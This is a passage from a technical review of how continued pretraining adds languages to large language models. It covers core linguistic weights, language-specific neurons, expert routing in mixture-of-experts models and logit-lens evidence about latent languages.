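That name may be too specific. A model that gave each of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000, so the damaged model did worse than uniform guessing. It was confidently predicting wrong tokens, which looks more like a general breakdown than a loss of grammar and vocabulary. In the 13-billion-parameter model, resetting a single weight in an early layer raised perplexity on Chinese text from 5.9 to 83,224. That weight is in one of two dimensions to which the model is extremely sensitive. The core includes more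 than these two, since removing ten other important dimensions was just as destructive. But removing any part that the model needs to produce sensible output would do similar damage, whether or not that part has anything to do with language.

The model could also learn more of a language without changes to the core. When Zhang and colleagues froze the top 5% of weights and trained the rest on 100,000 Arabic sentences, perplexity on Arabic reached 3.56, compared with 3.57 when they trained everything. Freezing those weights reduced forgetting too. Perplexity on Chinese, which wasn't in the training data, ended at 91 instead of 563.

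### Regions for single languages

To find weights that matter to only one language, Zhang and colleagues took the top 1% for that language and discarded any that were also in the top or bottom 1% for one of the other five. Removing the weights this left for Russian raised perplexity on Russian from 12.1 to 41.4 and on Ukrainian from 9.4 to 22.6. Perplexity on Italian rose only from 14.9 to 16.3, and it changed about as little on the other languages.

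Ukrainian wasn't among the six languages, so the procedure couldn't separate it from Russian. The region may be used for Slavic languages in general, or for the Cyrillic script. It also seems to have existed before the further training. Zhang and colleagues used that training to score the weights, but they seem to have removed them from the original Llama 2, because the baseline perplexities are those of that model.

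Removing the Arabic region lowered accuracy on Arabic exam questions from 25.6% to 1.5%; with the Vietnamese region removed instead, accuracy was 26.7%. But the test included only questions whose correct answer wasn't A, and removing the Arabic region made the model much more likely to choose A. That shift, rather than a loss of Arabic, could explain most of the drop.

### Damaging the core, then training on Chinese

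An earlier paper from the same group, *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), tested whether a model can rebuild its core elsewhere. It defined the core differently, as the weights that changed least, relative to their original values, during training on the six languages. This definition tends to select large weights, because a change of 0.02 is 1% of a weight of 2 but 20% of a weight of 0.1. The importance score also tends to select large weights, so the two cores may overlap.

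They damaged 1% of Llama 2's weights and then trained the model on posts from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. In one version they damaged the core and froze it in that state. In another they damaged the core but let training change it. As a control, they damaged and froze the weights that had changed most. They measured perplexity on other Chinese text and on English text:

| Chinese training samples | Chinese: control | Chinese: core frozen | Chinese: core trainable | English: control | English: core frozen | English: core trainable |
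|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 73,408 | 73,408 | 15.0 | 31,760 | 31,760 |
| 2,000 | 6.5 | 4,425 | 6.3 | 14.7 | 28,372 | 13.9 |
| 5,000 | 6.0 | 360 | 5.9 | 15.2 | 441,159 | 14.8 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 226 | 6.0 | 15.7 | 1,979,024 | 15.6 |
| 20,000 | 6.2 | 22.9 | 6.2 | 16.9 | 9,859 | 16.4 |
| 50,000 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.7 | 20.1 | 1,276 | 19.0 |

With the damaged core frozen, the model slowly regained its Chinese, so the other 99% of its weights must have taken over the core's role in Chinese. Its English stayed unusable. English would have recovered too if those weights had rebuilt what the core used to do for every language. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model relearned the basic rules of language in other regions, in a form biased towards Chinese. Training can therefore build new mechanisms for a language when the old ones are unavailable.

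When the core was trainable, training on 2,000 samples of Chinese reduced English perplexity from 31,760 to 13.9. The model can't have relearned English from Chinese text, so training must have repaired something that both languages use, and the rest of the network, which was still intact, could use it again.

Some of the English lost in the frozen version could be ordinary forgetting, since the training data was all Chinese. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own core, which they set to zero, and trained for longer. After 50,000 samples, perplexity on English was 12,455 with the core frozen and about 30 in the two comparison runs, so forgetting explains little of the difference at that point. After 200,000 samples, English perplexity was 5,302 with the core frozen, but it had risen to between 449 and 488 in the comparison runs. Perplexity on Chinese had fallen to 6.2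 with the core frozen, slightly better than an essentially undamaged Llama 2 before any further training, so the remaining weights had enough capacity to handle Chinese as well as the original model did.

Ordinary CPT starts with an intact core and usually trains it, so it resembles the trainable version of the experiment more than the frozen one. The experiment shows that a separate Chinese system can form, but training restored the shared system when the core was trainable.

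### Attention or feed-forward blocks?

Tran and colleagues argue that models adapt to a new language through attention. In their experiments, CPT changed the attention parameters more than the feed-forward ones, the attention components correlated more strongly with language-specific neurons, and replacing those components substantially lowered performance. Bandarkar and colleagues cite earlier work on cross-lingual fine-tuning that also found attention updates far more essential than feed-forward updates. They suggest this is because low-level language processing, such as syntax, needs access to earlier tokens, which attention provides.

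The size of the change is the weakest part of this evidence. *Diffract* found that restoring the least important heads to their original state could improve benchmark accuracy by up to 4%. Replacing components is a better test than measuring how much they changed, but as with a layer swap, the replacements may not fit the rest of the model.

*Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* seems to contradict Tran and colleagues, because it improved models' command of 12 languages without changing the attention weights. The team used the LAPE score to pick feed-forward neurons that were active mostly on one language, then trained only those neurons' weights on up to 100 million tokens of that language. In Llama 3.1 8B, they trained from 1,150 neurons for Georgian to 6,020 for Welsh, whose weights make up 0.2% to 0.9% of the model's parameters.

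The table gives averages over the 12 languages. Translation scores are in BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. The LoRA adapters were also confined to the feed-forward blocks.

| | Unmodified model | All parameters trained | LoRA | Random neurons trained | Selected neurons trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
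| Translation from English | 11.6 | 9.3 | 15.6 | 15.8 | 16.6 |
| Translation into English | 28.8 | 11.4 | 28.0 | 31.0 | 31.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 66.5 | 21.2 | 56.6 | 59.8 | 66.8 |
| Topic classification | 40.9 | 11.2 | 33.4 | 34.1 | 44.9 |
| General tests | 63.1 | 25.5 | 56.1 | 58.8 | 63.0 |

The run that trained all parameters does not represent ordinary CPT well. Its reading score is below the 25% that guessing would give, which is far worse than any of Swallow's losses. The team trained with only two texts per update and no replay, and the model evidently broke down.

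Training randomly chosen neurons achieved about 85% of the improvement in translation that training the selected neurons did, in both directions, so learning to translate hardly depended on finding the language's "own" neurons. The main advantage of training the selected neurons was that it didn't harm reading comprehension or performance on the general tests. This may be because these neurons are mostly inactive on other text. Their position could also matter, since most of them were in the upper layers, while the team drew the random ones evenly from all layers. A fairer control would take random neurons from the same layers as the selected ones.

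The two studies measure different things. Tran and colleagues let training change every weight and then tested which changes the model needed. The subnetwork team chose in advance which weights could change and tested whether changing only those was enough. A model could normally adapt through attention and still adapt when attention can't change, much as Llama 2 managed without its damaged core. The amounts of training also differ, since 100 million tokens is about a thousandth of Swallow's further training.

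The subnetwork study also doesn't compare attention with feed-forward blocks on equal terms. Apart from training the whole model, the only method it tested that changed attention was IA³, which rescales some activations using about half a million trainable parameters. IA³ raised scores for translation from English by only 0.4 points, but it had far fewer trainable parameters than the selected neurons, which had between 14 and 74 million. A direct test would train the same number of parameters in each kind of block while freezing the other kind.

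### Did the neurons exist before training?

The subnetwork team chose its neurons in the base model, so they already responded to the language before the further training. That training seems to have repurposed them. Each neuron in these models has three sets of weights. Two, the gate and up-projections, determine how strongly the neuron fires. The third, the down-projection, determines what it adds to the vector that passes through the layers. In later layers, the down-projections changed three to five times as much as the other two. The neurons therefore seem to respond to much the same text as before but add something different to the vector.

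The method can't show whether unrestricted CPT would recruit other neurons, because only the chosen ones could change. The randomly chosen neurons had no special link to the language but still learned to help with translation, which suggests that it could. We don't know whether they took on a new function or became better at an old one. To find out, researchers would have to record what each neuron responded to and how removing it affected the output, both before and after training.

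Training the selected neurons also made the model's representations of the 12 languages more similar to those of nine widely used languages. The average cosine similarity between the vectors for sentences and their translations reached 0.905, compared with 0.877 after training random neurons. A separate system for each language would more likely have moved the vectors apart.

### What language-specific neurons do

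Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, propose that some neurons move text between a language's own region of activation space and a region that languages share. They tested this in finished models, including Llama 3 8B, with Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian. For each neuron, they compared the vector just before the feed-forward block, h, with the same vector after adding only that neuron's contribution, c:

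score = the average of [sim(h + c, C) − sim(h, C)]

Here sim is cosine similarity and C is the centre of the target region, found by averaging the vectors of many sentences. A positive score means that the neuron moves the vector towards the target. In layers 1 to 20 they looked for neurons that move the vector into the shared region, which they call Type-1 neurons. In layers 21 to 32 they looked for Type-2 neurons, which move it out of the shared region and back to the language's own region.

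They then switched off the top 1,000 Type-1 neurons, about 0.2% of all neurons. Normally, a sentence's vector is more similar to that of its English translation than to that of an unrelated English sentence. Without these neurons, most of that difference disappeared. This is partly built into the selection, since they had chosen neurons for moving vectors in that direction. The effect on answering factual questions is more independent evidence. The table covers questions that the intact model answered reasonably well, scored from 0 to 1 for word overlap with the correct answer:

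| | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Change without Type-1 neurons | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.41 | −0.49 |
| Change without random neurons | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

The pattern across languages does not fit the hypothesis well. Dutch and Italian start out closest to English inside the model, so they should need the least help to reach the shared region, yet they were harmed most. This may be because their Type-1 neurons also do more general work. These neurons overlap heavily between the two languages and are barely more active on their own language than on others.

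Type-2 neurons are more language-specific. Tezuka and Inoue measured how well each neuron's activity predicts whether a sentence is in a given language, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Korean, the top 100 Type-2 neurons scored 0.33 and the top 100 Type-1 neurons scored 0.05. Many of the language-specific neurons that earlier studies found may therefore help turn shared meanings into words of one language. In that case, a new language would need its own neurons mostly for writing, which fits the finding that resetting the last layers damaged Gemma's translations.

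Steering experiments also suggest that these neurons affect the choice of language more than the knowledge behind an answer. In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) set each of these neurons to its highest average activity on any sentence in its language. This shifted the model's preference towards an answer in that language in about 92% of cases. But amplifying the neurons for the language of the question raised accuracy on a knowledge test by only 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points on average in the six models tested.

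### Related languages share neurons

How far languages share neurons depends partly on the method. Kojima and colleagues, who looked for neurons that separate one language from five others, found less than 5% overlap between languages. Tezuka and Inoue, who didn't require neurons to be exclusive, found much more. The table gives the share of each pair's neurons that the two languages have in common:

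| Pair | Type-1 neurons | Type-2 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch and Italian | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Japanese and Korean | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Japanese and Dutch | 0.39 | 0.23 |

The subnetwork team also found moderate overlap between the neurons for Slovak and Slovenian, and between those for Latvian and Lithuanian. A new language can therefore start with neurons the model already uses for a related one.

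Overlap in a finished model doesn't show which language used the neurons first. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) varies the timing by training models on one language and introducing a second at different points. Across 105 language pairs, when the second language was present from the start, the number of shared neurons was not significantly related to the grammatical distance between the languages. The relationship became stronger the later the second language was introduced. The neurons a second language uses therefore seem to depend on what the model has already built for the first. Reuse would predict this, although a shared neuron may do a different job in each language.

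### Counting neurons before and after training

Counting language-specific neurons before and after CPT would give more direct evidence, but few studies have done so, and the counts are easy to misread. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) lists 617 neurons for Maltese in Llama 3.1 when it keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE scores, and 5,043 when it keeps 5%. The subnetwork team also kept 5% but compared Maltese with a different set of languages, and found 3,015.

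A high count doesn't mean a model performs well in a language, either. At the 1% cut-off, *Language Arithmetics* lists 1,492 neurons for Tibetan and only 269 for French. French probably shares more neurons with the other European languages in the comparison, while Tibetan has its own script and no close relative among them. So if a language's count rose after CPT, the model might have built new mechanisms for it, or it might only have become better at recognising the script.

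*How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) counted how many of ten languages activated each neuron before and after multilingual alignment, a kind of fine-tuning that transfers abilities from well-resourced languages to others. After alignment, fewer neurons were active for only one language, and more were active for several or all ten. Alignment is meant to increase sharing between languages, so CPT on raw text may not have the same effect. If it does, a newly taught language could have fewer neurons of its own after CPT than before.

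## Does a mixture-of-experts model set experts aside for the new language?

Many recent models are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. In each layer, they replace the feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small component called the router chooses a few of them for each token. The router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to give every expert a score, turns the scores into probabilities with softmax, and sends the token to the k experts with the highest probabilities. The layer then sums those experts' outputs, weighted by their probabilities.

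If continued pretraining builds a separate system for a new language, some experts may end up serving only that language. Researchers can check for this directly by recording which experts each token is routed to. In dense models, they have to infer a separate system from the activity of single neurons.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) gives some reason to treat experts as meaningful units. It tested 30 randomly chosen experts in OLMoE, a small open model, on sentences written to match a description of what each expert does. On sentences written for other experts in the same layer, the router almost never selected the tested experts, and they contributed almost nothing to the output.

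### Measuring a language's use of experts

Researchers first average the router's probabilities over many tokens of a language, which gives each expert e a share qₑ. The router entropy of the language is the entropy of these shares, calculated as for LAPE but in bits: H(q) = −Σₑ qₑ log₂ qₑ. It is high when the router spreads the language evenly over the experts and low when a few experts do most of the work. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the shares of two languages, p and q, through their average m = (p + q)/2:

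JSD = H(m) − ½ [H(p) + H(q)]

It is 0 if the two languages use the experts in identical proportions, and 1 bit if they have no expert in common.

If English uses all four experts in a layer equally, its entropy is 2 bits. If Hebrew uses only the first two, equally, its entropy is 1 bit. The average shares are then 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.125, with an entropy of 1.81 bits. The divergence is that figure minus the mean of the two languages' entropies, 1.81 − 1.5, or 0.31 bits. If English also used just two experts equally, both languages would have an entropy of 1 bit, but the divergence would be 0 if they used the same pair and 1 bit if they used pairs with no expert in common. Entropy alone therefore can't show whether a language has experts of its own.

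### Expert use before CPT

Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, ran the same sentences in English and 12 other languages through four fully trained MoE models. In general, routing for the other languages differed most from routing for English in the first and last layers and least in the middle, much like the pattern in dense models. OLMoE, whose training text was almost all English, showed this pattern for French and Chinese but not for most of the other languages.

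The more closely a language's routing in the middle layers matched that of English, the better the models answered reading questions in it. To test whether sharing experts causes the better performance, Bandarkar and colleagues raised the scores of the middle-layer experts that each model uses for mathematics in English. Accuracy on mathematics in ten other languages rose from 76.4% to 78.0% in Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 68.9% to 71.5% in GPT-OSS-20B. Extending the intervention slightly beyond the middle layers lowered accuracy. The gains are small, and the team tuned the intervention separately for each model, but the experiment gives more direct evidence of a causal effect than a correlation does.

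*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) found that when a language has little training data, models rely more on experts that serve only that language, and they perform worse in it. Before continued pretraining, such exclusive experts therefore seem to indicate that a model has learned a language poorly. Continued pretraining could either train these experts to handle the language well or shift its processing to the shared experts.

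### Seven languages in OLMoE

Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, expected the first outcome, with routing becoming more sensitive to language and the languages moving apart. They continued pretraining OLMoE on 35 billion tokens of English, Arabic, Czech, Spanish, Finnish, Hindi and Russian, with equal numbers of documents in each language. Each of OLMoE's 16 layers has 64 experts, 8 of which process any given token.

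In the last layer of the base model, the router sent English text to very different experts from the other six languages. Those six, even Finnish and Hindi, largely shared one small group of experts.

Continued pretraining mostly spread the model's use of experts more evenly. The entropy of expert use for the six other languages rose towards that of English without quite reaching it. The average divergence in expert use between languages fell slightly in the first layer, stayed about the same in the middle layers and grew mainly in the last ones. Khandelwal and colleagues concluded that their prediction held only in the final layers. This fits the evidence from dense models that a language needs its own processing mostly for generating text.

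The model learned the form of these languages better than it learned to understand them. It preferred grammatical Finnish sentences to ungrammatical ones 96.3% of the time, up from 75.3%. In reading comprehension, where guessing would score 25%, it reached only 33% to 37% in the six languages, and its English score fell from 59% to 39%. Routing might look different in a model that understood the languages better.

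#### Shared tokens or related languages?

In the last layer, languages that shared more tokens had more similar routing, with a rank correlation of −0.56 between token overlap and routing divergence across language pairs. Hindi and Marathi share about 90% of their tokens and used similar experts, while English and Dutch, which are also related, share about 9% and used different ones. Other measures of distance between languages predicted routing less well, with correlations ranging from 0.11 for language family to 0.46 for geography, which was not far behind token overlap.

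Token overlap depends partly on the tokenizer. OLMoE's tokenizer has only about 50,000 tokens and suits English, so it probably breaks Hindi and Marathi into the same short pieces of Devanagari. Some of the apparent language specialisation in the last layers may therefore be script specialisation, as with the language-specific neurons of dense models. Extending the vocabulary could also change the routing by itself, because whole-word Hindi tokens would overlap less with Marathi text. Khandelwal and colleagues kept the original vocabulary, so their experiment doesn't test this.

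### Training under 2% of the parameters

Khandelwal and colleagues next tested whether the specialised experts are useful for learning related languages. After CPT, they trained the model separately on Catalan, Estonian, Marathi, Slovak, Ukrainian and Urdu, using about 300 million tokens for each. For each new language, they selected the experts specialised for a related language from the first stage, such as Hindi for Marathi. An expert counted as specialised for Hindi if the model used it for Hindi more than for any other language, by at least 1 percentage point. This usually gave five to seven experts in each of the last two layers.

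The table gives average accuracy on the grammar test in the six languages. Every version that trained only some experts also trained the routers of the last two layers.

| Parts trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the model after the first stage) | 76.9% |
| Random experts, as many as in the next row | 73.8% |
| The related language's experts | 78.7% |
| The 20 experts per layer most specific to that language | 77.7% |
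| The related language's experts and five widely shared experts per layer | 83.6% |
| All experts in the last two layers | 84.6% |
| The whole model | 89.7% |

Training the language's experts together with the shared ones changed under 2% of the model's parameters and gave about half the improvement that training all of them did. Adding a few shared experts helped far more than adding more language-specific ones. Even in the layers where languages separate most, learning a new language seems to depend heavily on experts that all the languages use.

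The comparison with random experts is limited evidence because the router may have sent those experts few tokens of the new language, leaving them little to learn from. The team also didn't train the shared experts alone, so the language-specific ones may have contributed little to the best result.

A longer run on Marathi shows how much the languages depend on one another. Training only the selected and shared experts and their routers on 800 million tokens reduced accuracy in Russian from 96.0% to 71.1%, and in Arabic, Czech and Finnish by 15 to 20 points. Training the whole model on the same text left Russian at 95.7%. Training only the experts and routers did much less damage with the other five languages.

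### Hebrew and Japanese in larger models

*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues, 2026) studied Hebrew in two models with about 30 billion parameters and 128 routed experts per MoE layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B is an ordinary transformer. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano combines attention with Mamba-2 recurrent layers, and each of its MoE layers also has one expert that processes every token. The continued pretraining data was about 60% Hebrew and 40% English.

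They calculated entropy from the number of tokens each expert received. With 128 experts, the maximum is log₂ 128, or 7 bits. In most layers of the Qwen base model, entropy was between about 5.0 and 5.5 bits for both Hebrew and English, equivalent to spreading tokens evenly over 32 to 45 experts. In the last layers, Hebrew's entropy dropped sharply, to well below that of English. The Nemotron base model had higher entropy overall but showed the same drop.

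Continued pretraining raised Hebrew's entropy above English's in most layers of both models. The drop in the last layers almost disappeared in Nemotron and shrank in Qwen.

Bar Joseph and colleagues also scored how strongly each expert favours one language. If a_he and a_en are the average probabilities the router gives an expert on Hebrew and English text, the score is

(a_he − a_en) / (a_he + a_en)

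They counted an expert as shared if its score was between −0.1 and 0.1. They made the same comparison for Japanese, using a version of the Qwen model that the Swallow project had trained further on Japanese.

| Model | Specific to the target language | Specific to English | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Hebrew, base | 28 | 44 | 56 |
| Qwen and Hebrew, after CPT | 22 | 19 | 87 |
| Nemotron and Hebrew, base | 18 | 16 | 94 |
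| Nemotron and Hebrew, after CPT | 0 | 1 | 127 |
| Qwen and Japanese, base | 25 | 36 | 67 |
| Qwen and Japanese, after CPT | 23 | 20 | 85 |

These counts probably exaggerate the sharing. The team averaged the scores of experts with the same number across all layers, but expert 17 in one layer has no connection with expert 17 in another. If one favours Hebrew and the other English, the average can make both look shared. A comparison within each layer avoids this problem and also indicates sharing. In Nemotron, the average cosine similarity between Hebrew and English expert use rose from 0.818 to 0.957.

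Languages can move closer to English and further from each other at the same time, so the increase in sharing does not necessarily conflict with the growing separation in OLMoE's last layers. Bar Joseph and colleagues compared one language with English, while Khandelwal and colleagues averaged over pairs of languages. Most of those pairs did not include English, and their languages had started out with nearly the same routing. In OLMoE, however, English was still routed differently from the other languages after CPT.

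#### CPT compared with supervised fine-tuning

For Japanese, the team also compared CPT with supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). The fine-tuned model, Shisa-Qwen3-30B, started from the same base model and had no CPT. It used its experts somewhat more evenly than the base model in the middle layers, but its expert use in the last layers was almost identical to the base model's. The Swallow model's difference from the base model did not shrink in the last layers.

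This doesn't establish that only continued pretraining (CPT) can change the last layers. The two Japanese models came from different developers, who used different data and training settings. In Nemotron, supervised fine-tuning on Hebrew removed the drop, although it left the experts less evenly used than CPT did.

#### Did the change in routing improve the models?

Bar Joseph and colleagues link the broader routing to better test results. After continued pretraining, the average Hebrew score rose from 65.6 to 68.0 in Nemotron and from 61.9 to 62.7 in Qwen, and the average Japanese score rose from 59.8 to 61.5. Nemotron's routing recovered more completely than Qwen's, and its Hebrew score rose more, but two models are too few to show a relationship.

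Nearly all of Nemotron's net gain came from one of six tests, Israeli trivia, where its score rose from 58.1 to 72.1. Qwen's trivia score fell, although its expert use had also become more even. Facts in the training text are a simpler explanation for the trivia gain than a change in routing.

### A loss that spreads the load

Developers usually add a term to the training loss that stops the router from overusing a few experts. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives its common form:

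L = L_task + λ n Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here L_task is the usual prediction loss, n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of token assignments that expert i receives in a batch, Pᵢ is its average router probability, and λ sets the strength of the term. With four equally used experts, n Σ fᵢPᵢ is 4 × 4 × 0.25², or 1. If only two of the four are used, in equal shares, it is 4 × 2 × 0.5², or 2. Training can therefore lower the loss by spreading tokens more evenly across the experts, whether or not this improves the predictions.

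The term applies to all the tokens in a batch together, which may explain much of the change in entropy. When Hebrew makes up 1% of the text, the router can send all of it to a few experts and still balance the load by sending English to the others. When Hebrew makes up 60%, sending it all to a few experts would overload them, so the term pushes the router to spread it across more experts.

Both studies used such a term during CPT, Khandelwal and colleagues with a weight of 0.01 and Bar Joseph and colleagues with 0.002. Bar Joseph and colleagues also tried a weight of 0 and found that the routing stayed closer to the base model's, so at least part of the spreading depended on the term. They took the smaller change in routing as a sign that the model was adapting less well to Hebrew, but the experts could have learned Hebrew without a change in routing.

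Similar changes occur without a new language. In *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), an abrupt switch from web text to mathematical text made expert use uneven, but most of the imbalance disappeared within about 80 training steps. The balancing method also matters. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) continued OLMoE's pretraining on code and found that one measure of imbalance stayed more than four times as high with the usual loss term as with methods that adjust each expert's score directly. Stronger balancing also sent tokens to experts that the router wouldn't otherwise have chosen.

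The balancing term doesn't force languages to share experts, though. The load would also be even if Hebrew used 60% of the experts and English used the other 40%, but neither model moved towards such a split. The rise in similarity is therefore better evidence against separate experts than the rise in entropy is. But it doesn't show that the shared experts do the same job in both languages, because any two languages spread widely over the same experts will have similar routing.

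### Experts can change while the router stays fixed

Each expert is a small network with its own neurons, so a mechanism for Hebrew could form inside an expert that also processes English, and routing data would not reveal it. Chu, Pai and Ma (2026), in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, show that a model can improve in a new language without any training of its routers. They froze the routers of a small English-trained MoE model and trained everything else on 0.5 billion tokens of German. The loss on German text fell from 4.22 to 2.52, about the same improvement as in a dense model.

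Freezing the routers didn't keep the routing completely constant, because training changed the vectors the routers received. Averaged over German, books, mathematics and code, 21.7% of tokens went to a different set of experts after training, compared with 30.7% when the routers were trained too. Further training on the original kind of text changed the experts for 11% of tokens, so some of the shift wasn't caused by the new material. The model depended heavily on its routing. Before the further training, giving each token the experts chosen for another token in the same text raised the loss by 4.47.

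Different routing can also produce equally good models, as *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) found for several router designs in small language models. If continued pretraining routes Hebrew to different experts, those experts may compute much the same thing as the ones that handled it before.

#### Copying the routes into the base model

A more direct test is to give the base model the trained model's routing and check whether its performance improves. Neither study of CPT did this, but *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) did it for two methods that leave all the model's weights frozen. Prompt tuning adds learned vectors to the input, and prefix tuning adds them to the attention blocks in every layer. The study used both methods to adapt a chat version of Qwen3-30B-A3B to label offensive comments.

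Both methods changed the routing considerably. On the tokens of the comments, they replaced just over a fifth of the experts the base model would have used. The team then ran the base model again and made it use the adapted model's experts and weightings on those tokens:

| | Prompt tuning | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's score (from 0 to 1) | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| Adapted model's score | 0.832 | 0.807 |
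| Change in the base model with the adapted routes | −0.002 | +0.034 |
| Change with as many experts replaced at random | −0.012 | +0.014 |

The new routes produced almost none of the improvement. Most of the shift in routing seems to have been a side effect of changes in the vectors. Aleksandrov and colleagues copied the routes only while the model read the comments, so routing could still have mattered while the model wrote its answers, or in combination with the changed vectors.

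*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a similar result for reinforcement learning, which does change the weights. Within 20 training steps, the busiest expert's load in one layer grew from 6 to 16 times the average. When the developers restored the router's original weights and left the rest of the model as trained, the load returned almost to normal and test scores stayed the same.

Changing the router alone can still improve a model. Aleksandrov and colleagues also trained only the routers of the base model, with every expert frozen, and its score rose from 0.461 to 0.800. This changed less of the routing on the comments than prompt or prefix tuning had. The old experts could evidently do the task once the router combined them differently, which is a clear case of old components with new connections. The size of a routing change, which the Hebrew, Japanese and OLMoE studies measured, is therefore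 a poor guide to its importance.

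## Does the model go on working through its first language, or build a second system?

A model that learns Japanese after English could answer a Japanese question by converting it into something close to English, working out the answer and converting that back into Japanese. It could instead work with concepts that belong to no particular language, or use a second system to handle Japanese from beginning to end. Layer swaps, neuron counts and routing records don't clearly distinguish between these possibilities, so several teams have tried to find out which language the middle layers use.

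### English in the middle of Llama 2

The best-known result comes from Wendler and colleagues' 2024 paper on Llama 2. As Zhong and colleagues summarise it, when the model translates between two languages other than English, the logit lens first shows the English word for the answer, and the target-language word replaces it only in later layers. Wendler and colleagues concluded that Llama 2 has a space of abstract concepts closer to English than to other languages. This is a weaker claim than the popular version, in which the model translates everything into English and back.

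Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, found much the same in the smallest Llama 2. English was weaker in the middle layers of Aya 23, a more multilingual model, and weaker still in the Swiss model Apertus, where the target language also appeared earlier. The latent language seems to depend on the training data, so continued pretraining might change it.

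### Japanese beside English after CPT

Zhong and colleagues tested this on three models with 13 billion parameters: Llama 2, Swallow and LLM-jp. LLM-jp's developers trained it from scratch on 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese. The tests used 166 words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese. The models had to translate each word, repeat it, or fill it in where it was missing from a description. Japanese and Chinese share many characters, so the team chose words that are written differently in the two languages.

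| Language of the answer | Llama 2, middle layers | Swallow, middle layers | LLM-jp, middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | English | English and Japanese | Mostly Japanese |
| French | English | Both, English stronger | Both, English stronger |
| Chinese | English | Both, English stronger | Both, Japanese stronger |

Even after training on about 90 billion tokens of Japanese, Swallow still favoured English internally when producing French or Chinese. LLM-jp favoured whichever of its two main languages was closer to the target language. Swallow didn't follow this pattern consistently. When it translated between French and Chinese, more Japanese appeared in its intermediate processing when the target was French than when it was Chinese.

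Part of the difference between Llama 2 and Swallow may come from the added vocabulary. Zhong and colleagues calculated a word's probability at a layer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.4, a one-token word scores 0.4 and a three-token word scores 0.4³, or 0.064. Swallow uses fewer tokens for the same Japanese word, so the word can score higher in Swallow even if each token's probability is the same.

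Another of their results suggests that the two languages share most of their representation. When the lens reading switched from one language to another across the layers, only a few of the vector's 5,120 dimensions changed. Two separate systems would more likely have produced vectors that differed throughout.

But the latent language may influence the content of an answer. The team asked a few questions whose answers vary between countries, such as which month the Japanese school year begins in. The middle layers favoured answers that fitted the culture of the latent language, and later layers corrected them.

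### Where Japanese appears in reasoning models

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) applied the lens to three models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The first was Qwen-3-8B. The second was a version of it that the Swallow project had trained further on Japanese and then tuned to reason in English. Jinnai made the third, CAT-Thinking, by training the Swallow version to reason in Japanese.

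Jinnai measured how strongly each layer favoured non-English tokens just before the first word of the reasoning. The original Qwen turned to English at an earlier layer than the other two models. The table shows how much more CAT-Thinking favoured non-English tokens than Swallow did, on a scale where a preference of 1 is close to the maximum:

| Task | Middle layers | Last six layers |
|---|---|---|
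| Science questions in English | −0.10 | +0.44 |
| The same questions in Japanese | −0.05 | +0.57 |
| Competition mathematics | +0.02 | +0.34 |
| Programming | +0.03 | +0.55 |

Training a model to reason in Japanese changed its last layers a great deal and its middle layers only a little, and the direction of the change in the middle layers depended on the task. A language can therefore dominate a model's written reasoning without becoming more prominent in its middle layers.

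The measure can't distinguish Japanese from Chinese because the two share so many characters. Jinnai looked at individual tokens and found a lot of Chinese in the middle layers of Qwen and Swallow, but mostly Japanese in those of CAT-Thinking. A non-English result in this model family is therefore weak evidence for a Japanese system.

CPT made Japanese reasoning much easier to train. Once rewarded for reasoning in Japanese, the Swallow version of Qwen did so in every case within a few hundred steps. When Jinnai gave the original Qwen the same preparation and reward, only 6 of 192 reasoning texts contained any Japanese after 15,000 steps. But a reward can only strengthen behaviour that a model already sometimes shows, so CPT may simply have made the model more likely to start reasoning in Japanese.

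### Does the lens show how the model works?

The logit lens shows which words a vector resembles, not what later layers compute from it. *PatchLens* (2026), which describes interpretability tools for non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite even the word the lens ranks first at layer 10.

Other methods also give different results for the same vectors. Bayazit and colleagues compared the logit lens with two alternatives. The tuned lens uses a learned map to estimate the last-layer vector from a middle-layer vector, then decodes that estimate into vocabulary tokens. The other method learns which region of activation space text in each language occupies, then checks which region a new vector falls in, without using the vocabulary.

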